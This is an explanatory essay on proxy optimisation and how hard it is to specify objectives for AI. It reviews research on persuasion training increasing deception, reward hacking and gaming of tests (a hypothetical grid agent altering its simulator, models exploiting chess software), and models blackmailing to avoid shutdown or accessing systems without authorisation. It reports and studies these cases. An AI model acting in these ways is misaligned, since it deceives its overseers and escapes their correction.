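People in competitive systems often care about more than winning. Many scientists want to find things out and would work more carefully if their careers allowed it. An earlier model of science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath left out such motives. Laboratories that sacrificed rigour for output came to dominate in the model, although it did not assume that any scientist responded to incentives. Braganza added competitors who value the goal for its own sake to test whether they could stop the decline.

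He represents the way each of his 100 competitors works, or their practice, as a direction. The proxy and the goal are also directions, separated by an angle *γ*. A practice at an angle *θ* from the proxy turns effort *e* into *e* cos *θ* of the proxy and *e* cos(*γ* − *θ*) of the goal. In the main version *γ* is 45°, so ten units of effort aimed entirely at the proxy produce 10 of the proxy and 7.1 of the goal, while ten aimed entirely at the goal produce 7.1 of the proxy and 10 of the goal. Someone devoted to the goal would need 14.1 units of effort to reach a proxy score of 10. Because the cost of effort rises with its square, that is twice the cost of reaching the same score by aiming at the proxy.

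At every step, the competitors adjust their effort in their own interest. Those whose proxy score is below a threshold count as losers and may drop out. A newcomer replaces each one that drops out, copying a winner's practice with a small random change.

When the competitors cared only about winning, their practices drifted towards the proxy, and drifted faster when a larger share of them were losers. Over 100 steps, performance on the goal was highest when about 60% were losers, because milder competition gave competitors less reason to work and fiercer competition made many of them give up. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners.

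When the competitors also cared moderately about the goal, the drift stopped before it reached the proxy, even over 10,000 steps. Those whose practices did least for the goal got less satisfaction from their work, put in less effort and tended to lose. The drift stopped at about the same point at every level of competition, and the best share of losers fell to about 20%. Braganza calls this "lock-in", because everyone values the goal and knows they are doing little for it, yet practices do not improve. When he let the competitors choose their practices as well as their effort, they settled about twice as far from the proxy.

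It is unclear how well this applies to real institutions. A scientist may well work harder on research she believes in, but an automated trading program works the same way whether or not its trades serve any purpose. The brake in Braganza's model could therefore weaken as software takes over more of the work. He also defines the proxy as a summary of whatever makes a practice succeed, so competition selects for the proxy by definition. The size of the angle in any real system remains an open question, and it can't be derived from the model.

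### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become less honest as they learn to win people over. They took the name from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which describes how competition can leave everyone worse off. *“Moloch's bargain”?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces Alexander's Moloch to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and quotes Alexander's explanation that blaming a demon "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

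El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items per task for misleading claims.

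The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
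| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. With these included, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The changes could be subtle. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, one trained model put the death toll at 80, when the news article had said at least 78.

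The increases look larger in relative terms. El and Zou's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the run that gained 6.3 points in sales, while the run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points.

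The evidence is much stronger for some tasks than for others. In sales, the increases amount to three or four extra misleading pitches in about a thousand, which could easily be chance. About 49 of Qwen's posts contained disinformation after training, compared with 17 before, which is harder to dismiss. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require dishonesty. In Price's formula, the covariance between honesty and success can be positive or negative, depending on the audience and on how the model behaved beforehand.

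The simulated audience is a limitation, because real customers may know the product and punish false claims. El and Zou tested one sales model on people, who preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This is close to the simulated result, but it shows only that the pitches were persuasive. They did not run the same test for elections or social media.

In training, each model's drafts competed only with its own other drafts, so the experiment covers the effect on one seller, not on a whole market. The outcome could be worse if every seller trained a model this way. Each would face equally persuasive rivals, so the gains in win rate would cancel out, but the extra false claims would remain. Any seller that went back to the untrained model would lose customers to the others.

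### A good rule for one part

A designer can usually write a reasonable cost function for one part of a system. Suppose the owner of the most accurate publisher in the earlier example tells its editors to minimise errors. The rule works, and the publisher's accuracy stays at 0.9. But its market share falls from 33% to 1.5% over ten rounds, and average accuracy falls to 0.53.

Changing what brings success has a larger effect. If a public fund supported accurate reporting until all three publishers grew at the same rate, the covariance would be zero and average accuracy would stay at 0.70. The publishers would then start responding to the fund. If it judged accuracy by counting published corrections, the least accurate publisher could improve its rating by no longer printing them.

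The way people respond to a policy can defeat it even when nobody is trying to cheat. When a city builds new roads to relieve congestion, the extra space attracts more drivers, and traffic may end up as bad as before. If the city closes one street to through traffic, drivers move to the next. During parts of the Covid-19 pandemic, people grew less careful when cases fell and more careful when they rose, so measures that reduced infections also led people to relax. The planners and health officials may each have had a sensible objective for the part they controlled. A cost function for the whole system would have to account for all these responses, as well as how people would respond to the cost function itself.

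## The argument that no complete cost function can be written

Planners who discover that new roads attract new drivers can add that effect to their model and try again. Many writers on AI safety think that corrections like this would never be enough for a very powerful system, because there would always be something left to correct. Their argument has four premises:

1. The goal depends on more features than anyone can list.
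2. Any written objective carries a finite amount of information.
3. Strong optimisation exploits whatever the objective leaves out.
4. People cannot find all the resulting failures in advance.

If all of these are true, then for any cost function people write, a strong enough optimiser will find an outcome that scores well but is bad by the goal, and that people didn't rule out beforehand. The conclusion is only about what people can write. If people have a consistent goal, a function that scores every outcome exactly as they value it exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to write it down.

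### More features than anyone can list

Lawyers and economists faced a version of this problem long before AI designers did. A complete contingent contract states what someone will receive for every action they might take in every possible state of the world. An employer who could write and enforce one could easily get a worker to do what the employer wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions that AI designers write. One of its examples is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which seems complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

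Contracts have gaps for several reasons. The parties may not think of a circumstance, or may decide it isn't worth drafting a clause to cover it. Some matters are hard to describe precisely or to prove in court. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons. Designers overlook side effects, save on engineering, want to reward things that no known method can teach a machine, and plan to revise the reward after seeing the results. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle a group of targets instead of finishing the race.

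Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This is convincing if it means that a list of everything that matters will usually be incomplete, but an objective can be safe without such a list. Reserving ten hours a week for untested subjects protected the school's whole untested curriculum without anyone having to list its contents. The length of the list is therefore a problem only if no short rule protects the omitted features that compete with the proxy.

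Sometimes an employer can avoid describing the goal. In a standard result that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite, the employer sells the project to the worker for a fixed sum and the worker keeps whatever it earns. The worker then has every reason to run it well, provided they can afford the price and don't mind the risk. A taxi company does something similar when it rents out a cab for a flat daily fee. This works only if the benefits arrive as money the worker can keep, so a school authority could not sell a head teacher the benefits of educated adults in the town twenty years later.

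Incomplete contracts also work well most of the time. Buyers and sellers of peas share an understanding of what counts as a proper delivery, and if they disagree, a judge can supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers work out how to build systems that can use law and culture to fill gaps in the same way.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Every written objective is finite, as are recipes and building codes, many of which are good enough. Finiteness is a problem only if a safe objective needs more information than people can supply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how much information such an objective needs.

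In the model, a designer gives an agent an objective, and the agent learns how the world works and then does whatever scores best. The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and the designer can't revise it. The bound concerns how many bits of information the objective contains about the designer's true preferences, which can't exceed the size of the message or dataset the designer used to convey those preferences.

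Marklund and colleagues contrast two robots. One runs on an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly generated reward. It would reshape the world into whatever arrangement scored best, and hardly any such arrangement would be good for people. Marklund and colleagues call any result below a safety threshold catastrophic. The designer sets this threshold between the values that the two robots would achieve. It can be as high as the value of the best untrained behaviour, so "catastrophic" covers a wide range of results.

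Let *V* be the threshold. Let *b* be the baseline, which is roughly the average value that the superintelligent robot would produce (strictly, the average plus half a standard deviation). Let *p* be the attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. To reach the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits:

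(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*))]

The part in square brackets is a KL divergence. It grows with the amount of information needed to pick out a safe outcome, and it is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The factor 1/*p* is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose someone sends a friend to buy a novel from a shop, and neither knows what it stocks. If the shop has a one in a hundred chance of stocking any given title, the friend will need a list of about a hundred suitable novels, which takes about a hundred times as much information as naming one.

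Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a billion. The bracket comes to 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits, so the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A reward model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, so the bound is no obstacle in this case, although an objective that meets it may still be unsafe.

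The result is very different for an AI agent that writes and runs a company's software. Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe, including requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. When safe outcomes are very rare, the bracket is approximately *V* times the number of bits needed to identify one. If that takes a terabyte, the threshold is 0.5 and the attainability is one in a million, the objective needs about 500,000 terabytes, which is more information about their preferences than anyone could supply.

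The two cases differ mainly in how rare they take safe outcomes to be. The bracket grows only with the logarithm of that rarity, so lowering the baseline from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the bracket from 4 bits to 9. To raise it to half a terabyte, the baseline would need about 2.4 trillion zeros after the decimal point. Exact records of the future may vary that much, but most of the variation doesn't matter to anyone. The designer has to identify a safe record, but any safe record will do. The full length of a record can therefore greatly overstate what the designer has to specify. If only a megabyte in a terabyte of logs affects whether the outcome is safe, the designer has to specify at most a megabyte.

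### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that a power cut on Monday would be bad learns nothing about a power cut on Tuesday. Real preferences have far more structure, and Marklund and colleagues describe this assumption as a limitation. They therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, and all the outcomes in a group have the same value. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group, but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the group.

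Marklund and colleagues doubt that this will help much. They consider a world without chance, in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than any single member, and the bound doesn't change.

The opposite assumption almost eliminates the bound. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the requirement falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real groups lie between these extremes, and nobody has measured where. Some useful groups seem easy to reach, such as the futures in which an electricity grid keeps running about as well as it does now.

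The theorem also assumes that the designer writes the objective without knowing anything about the particular world the agent will face. Someone who manages an electricity grid already knows much about which outcomes are possible and doesn't need a plan for the rest. Designers can also keep giving information after the agent starts work. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could receive corrections as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn what people want from what it observes. This is the AI version of renegotiating a contract, and the bound doesn't apply to it.

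They also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is penalised for departing from untrained behaviour, much as in Gans's example. However little information the designer can convey, some objective within that limit, combined with some level of optimisation pressure, makes the agent do better on average than any untrained behaviour would. The main condition is that the best untrained behaviours sometimes differ in how well they turn out, so that choosing between them can improve the result.

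Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify how much optimisation pressure to apply, and the gain it guarantees may be tiny. But it does show that the bound, while a reason not to optimise a fixed objective without restraint, doesn't rule out optimising one moderately. Stopping early and staying close to a base model are both ways to do this, though they give up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

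### Whether strong optimisation exploits the gaps

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. It assumes that the quality of a system's work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited.

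Let *a* be the share of the system's behaviour that the evaluation drives, from 0 to 1. The rest follows what the designers value. If a feature has a weight of *w* for the designers and *r* in the evaluation, its weight in the system's decisions is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*. For an unmeasured feature, *r* is 0, so its weight is only (1 − *a*)*w*.

The school with 25 teaching hours shows what this does. Suppose tested and untested subjects are equally valuable, with a weight of 1 each, and the authority rewards tested subjects at 1 as well:

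| Influence of the evaluation (*a*) | Hours on tested subjects | Value by the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 24.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 5.0 |

Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured features never get more effort than would be best, and usually get less, so the result is worse than the best attainable outcome. The proof shows that the system does worse than a perfect one, though they present it as proof that reward hacking is inevitable. It doesn't compare the system with having no system. In their model, a more capable system also does more good. If the school with *a* = 0.5 had 50 hours instead of 25, it would spend 40 of them on tested subjects, and the value by the goal would rise from 6.7 to 9.5.

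Wang and Huang also propose an index that designers could calculate before releasing a system: a feature's weight in the system's decisions divided by its true weight. If effort is equally productive everywhere and the features are equally valuable, features with a higher index get more effort. They are mistaken, however, in claiming that a measured feature gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If the authority rewarded tested subjects at 0.8 and *a* were 0.5, the index for tested subjects would be 0.9. The school would still spend 19 hours on them, far more than the ideal 12.5, because the index for untested subjects would be only 0.5. Designers can use the index to compare features, but not to tell whether any one of them gets too much or too little effort.

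Wang and Huang's other main result concerns AI agents that use tools such as web browsers, databases and email. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since the agent may use the output of one wrongly in another. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, *T* tools need at least *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/4 checks. Suppose the developers can afford three checks per tool:

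| Tools | Checks needed | Checks the developers can afford | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 100% |
| 10 | 32.5 | 30 | 92% |
| 20 | 115 | 60 | 52% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 300 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 250,750 | 3,000 | 1% |

Coverage keeps falling towards zero unless spending on evaluation also grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think no developer could sustain that, though AI systems that write checks cheaply would make it easier. The calculation also treats every interaction as equally important. A developer with 100 tools would presumably use the 300 checks for the combinations most likely to cause serious damage.

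One objection is that a single evaluator could judge the whole of an agent's work without a separate check for each pair. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, and so leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. This reply is weak, because in their own model the designers' true goal is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the features. An evaluator that calculated that sum correctly would cause no distortion. The score only has to respond to each feature in the right proportion. It may be extremely hard to build an evaluator that does this for thousands of interactions, but not because it gives only one score.

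The argument needs a further step to get from a shortfall to serious harm. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, because a grid without protection can fail completely.

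Wang and Huang present their model of this kind of harm as a conjecture. They suggest that a system puts all its effort into the work until it reaches some level of capability, after which it gains more by making its work harder to evaluate. Beyond that point, a more capable system might do less good. Wang and Huang have not proved that such a point exists in general.

AI systems do exploit gaps when they have the means. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites an experiment in which researchers told language models to win against a strong chess program. Older models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they could not win legally. The evidence for exploitation is good, but the evidence that it usually leads to worse outcomes than having no system is much weaker, because most known cases were harmless or came from experiments designed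 to produce the behaviour.

### Finding the failures in advance

Designers can correct almost any particular failure once they know about it. Someone who foresaw the problem with the electricity grid could forbid the agent to change the safety limits or the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but say that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude beforehand.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that even a perfect objective would not be enough, because training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly. A neural network of limited size may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour. It learns from a finite sample of situations, and training stops before the network reaches the best solution it could represent. The finite sample matters most, because many different rules fit the same examples. An image classifier trained on photographs of insects among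 leaves may learn to associate leaves with insects, then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. More data will remove some of these errors, but no finite sample will remove them all.

A system may also change the situations it will face. Recommendations alter users' tastes, so a recommender tested on last year's users may not suit them once it has influenced them. Testing before release can't fully cover such effects.

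*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from this that nobody can tell when further optimisation will become harmful until it does, because that depends on the tail of the objective's errors, which designers can't measure in advance. The paper calls a strong Goodhart effect "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. It adds that highly capable systems may resist correction, since being switched off or modified would usually stop them from scoring well.

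The claim about locating the harmful point in advance is well supported, but the step from there to a strong Goodhart effect is weaker. Every proxy contains some error, yet for the employer choosing among a million applicants, harder selection kept helping despite large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the errors of general-purpose systems are likely to be of a worse kind, because they can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective ignores. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet measured those errors well enough to test it. An unpredicted failure also matters less if people can notice it early and reverse it, so the argument is strongest for failures that are sudden, hidden or permanent.

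Failures that researchers have identified and can measure are becoming much easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems in language models, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and kept improving them against public benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents began with a benchmark for every failure, so the experiment doesn't show that they could find failures nobody had described.

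Finding a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it in time. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these and a similar incident partly to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described this tendency in earlier reports on its models.

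### Objectives that nobody writes

The best reply to the whole argument is that nobody has to write the objective in full. People have written a great deal about what they want, in laws, novels, reviews and complaints, and language models learn from that text. They can infer that someone who orders peas doesn't want rotten ones. Designers can then describe what they want briefly and rely on the model to fill the gaps, much as a judge fills the gaps in a contract.

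This changes who supplies the information, but not how much is needed. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 2 terabytes. That is 4,000 times what the half-gigabyte case requires, but only 1/250,000 of what the 500,000-terabyte case requires. Whether a model can hold enough therefore depends on how much structure human preferences have. People from the same culture can usually fill the gaps in each other's instructions, which suggests that human preferences have a lot of structure.

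A model may also learn what people want without acting on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier tests found that AI models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several kinds of text, then placed it in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

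| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right behaviour helped only a little, although they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. Training on conversations in which the model advised users worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model took no action itself. Those conversations came to three million tokens, or a little over two million words, which is far too few to list every situation in which a model might misbehave.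 The training must have relied heavily on what the model had already learned. This is good evidence that a short description can change behaviour in cases it doesn't mention.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. In a separate experiment, they reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well.

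A low score on these tests can still be misleading. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on invented dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The test had become a poor guide to the behaviour it was meant to measure, which is Goodhart's law applied to a measure of alignment. Kutasov and colleagues say that their own tests cover a limited set of failures and can't rule out others.

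These experiments also don't test what happens when a system optimises hard for a flawed reward. Most of them trained the model to imitate good answers, which Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover because it applies to objectives that score outcomes. Commercial models also go through reinforcement learning, which does reward outcomes. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their training survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 point to that danger, since the model favoured its grader more as training went on.

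Newer models don't settle the matter in favour of the reply, because learned objectives still have serious gaps. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He says Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internal workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which may make failures harder for developers to detect. These reports don't show how often the models misbehave, or whether a written objective would have done any better.

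Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks learning has worked fairly well so far but may not continue to. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. These views are compatible if the danger grows as optimisation gets stronger.

OpenAI now also relies more on models to fill gaps in their instructions. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core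 Values* (2026) reports that the company removed much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people intend. OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries that users and developers can't override.

The new Spec resembles an incomplete contract more than a cost function. It fixes some terms, sets whose instructions take priority, and leaves the rest to interpretation. How well this works depends on the model doing the interpreting, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already favour, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Models most need guidance in those cases,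 because the values conflict and human writing gives no single answer.

Learned objectives therefore weaken the claim that people can't supply enough information, but they leave the claim about strong optimisation largely untested. Developers usually fix a model's parameters after training and then release it. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model is not explicitly maximising any outcome when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. They leave open when such a model is safe.

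## Whether a society has one objective to write down

All four premises assume there is a goal to describe, however long the description. That assumption is reasonable for one person who wants peas delivered on Tuesday. But the people in a society want different things, and some economists and philosophers doubt that a society has a single goal. If they are right, a designer could know exactly what every person wants and still not know what objective to write down.

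### Three voters and a cycle

Suppose a town can afford one new project, and three residents rank the options:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Bob | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Cai | Park | Clinic | Library |

Ann and Cai prefer the clinic to the library, Ann and Bob prefer the library to the park, and Bob and Cai prefer the park to the clinic. Each majority is two to one, but the majorities form a kind of cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No cost function can represent them, because it would have to assign the clinic a lower number than the library, the library a lower number than the park, and the park a lower number than the clinic.

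With a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result. If the residents first vote between the clinic and the library, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. If they start with the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. Training a reward model on the residents' comparisons would not help, because the model gives each option one score, and all three would score the same since each wins exactly half of its comparisons.

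The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains in detail:

1. The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
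4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second, as the residents found.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply if people's preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose three parents vote on whether a school should spend 10, 15 or 20 hours a week on tested subjects. One wants as few as possible, one wants as many as possible, and the third prefers 15, then 20, then 10. Fifteen hours beats each alternative two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting by an odd number of people always produces a ranking if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further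 it is from their favourite. But if the options differ in several ways at once, cycles usually become possible again.

Another way out is to drop the fifth condition, as the Borda count does. Suppose three voters rank four options, each giving 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, and so on. One ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 points and A wins. The ballot becomes a worse measure of what people want once they know how it will be counted. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was meant for honest people.

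The third possibility is to collect more than rankings. Voters might grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", and the option with the highest median grade would win. This satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, but it needs people to mean roughly the same thing by "good". Voters could also put numbers on how much they would benefit:

| | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
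| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Cai | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 19 |

The park has the highest total. But tripling Ann's numbers changes the totals to 35, 28 and 19, which reverses the order. Ann's preferences haven't changed, and neither have the relative sizes of the gaps between her values for the clinic, the library and the park. Adding up the numbers is therefore meaningful only if a unit of benefit to Ann can be compared with a unit to Bob. The economist Amartya Sen proved that without such comparisons, numerical utilities do not avoid Arrow's result.

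Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Sen's alternative, which uses comparable measures of welfare, or of what people are able to do and be. Sen's view is closer to how people decide. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a cold is comparing two patients' welfare, and few people would call that meaningless. Arrow's theorem shows that rankings alone are not enough to construct a social objective, but it does not rule out such an objective. Anyone who constructs one has to decide how to compare people, and others may reject that decision.

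### Values without a common scale

Even a single person may be unable to compare two options. Someone torn between careers in law and music might stay torn even if law paid £1,000 a year more. If the two careers were equal in value, the extra money should settle the choice. Philosophers take such cases as evidence that some values have no common scale, though the person might just be unsure which career is better.

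Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, apply this view to algorithms. They argue that people's values are too varied to combine into one number, and that designers should set boundaries and react quickly to problems, as legal systems do. They accept that a single objective may be enough for something simple, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In one of their examples, statisticians estimating three or more unrelated averages can reduce the expected total squared error by letting each estimate depend on the data for the others. Kloumann and Tygert think this is bizarre and blame the single score. A total can improve while one of its parts gets worse, which is a reason to choose totals carefully but doesn't prove that every total is unacceptable.

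Governments routinely put numbers on supposedly incomparable things. The US Environmental Protection Agency values reductions in the risk of death by what people would pay for them, and Britain's National Health Service counts years of life adjusted for quality. Refusing to use a number doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a hospital with one bed and two patients still has to choose. But the rate of exchange inferred from such choices may be one nobody would defend, and may differ from one decision to the next.

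In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called social problems that resist a clear statement "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. Unlike a chess puzzle, these problems don't come with rules and a test of success. The way planners define one already favours a solution. If they define poverty as low income, they will look at benefits, but if they define it as a lack of skills, they will look at schools. They never reach a point where the problem is solved, and usually stop because they run out of time or money. They also can't experiment freely, because projects such as a motorway through a neighbourhood are very hard to undo.

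Rittel and Webber were describing planning, and they did not prove that wicked problems lack an objective. Parts of a wicked problem can also be quite tame. Nobody could state the full goal of English healthcare, but the government could still set a sensible limit on waiting times for surgery.

### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. The argument relies on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Eckersley does not rely on Arrow's theorem because its assumptions may not apply to AI. A machine might be able to compare people's preferences, and might not have to stop them lying. The second point is doubtful, because people who know that a system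 will act on their stated preferences have a reason to exaggerate.

The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that most people find attractive. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Population | People and welfare | Principle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 100 | – | – |
| 2 | The same people at 101, plus a million at 1 | Helping everyone and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse | At least as good as 1 |
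| 3 | The same number as 2, all at 2 | Enough equality can make up for a loss to the few best off | At least as good as 2 |
| 4 | The same number as 3, all at 3 | If everyone is equal, higher welfare for all is better | Better than 3 |

By these steps, population 4 is better than population 1. But the fourth principle is that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If population 1 is that high-welfare population, it is at least as good as population 4, which is a contradiction. Any utility function must therefore violate at least one of the principles. Learning the function from human feedback won't help, because people who hold all four principles will give inconsistent feedback.

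Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. One option is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open, because if only one were open, the others would determine it. The second option is to give each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one step of the cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each step must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of *n* steps, at least one step therefore has a probability of at least 1/*n* of being broken, which is 25% for the four principles above.

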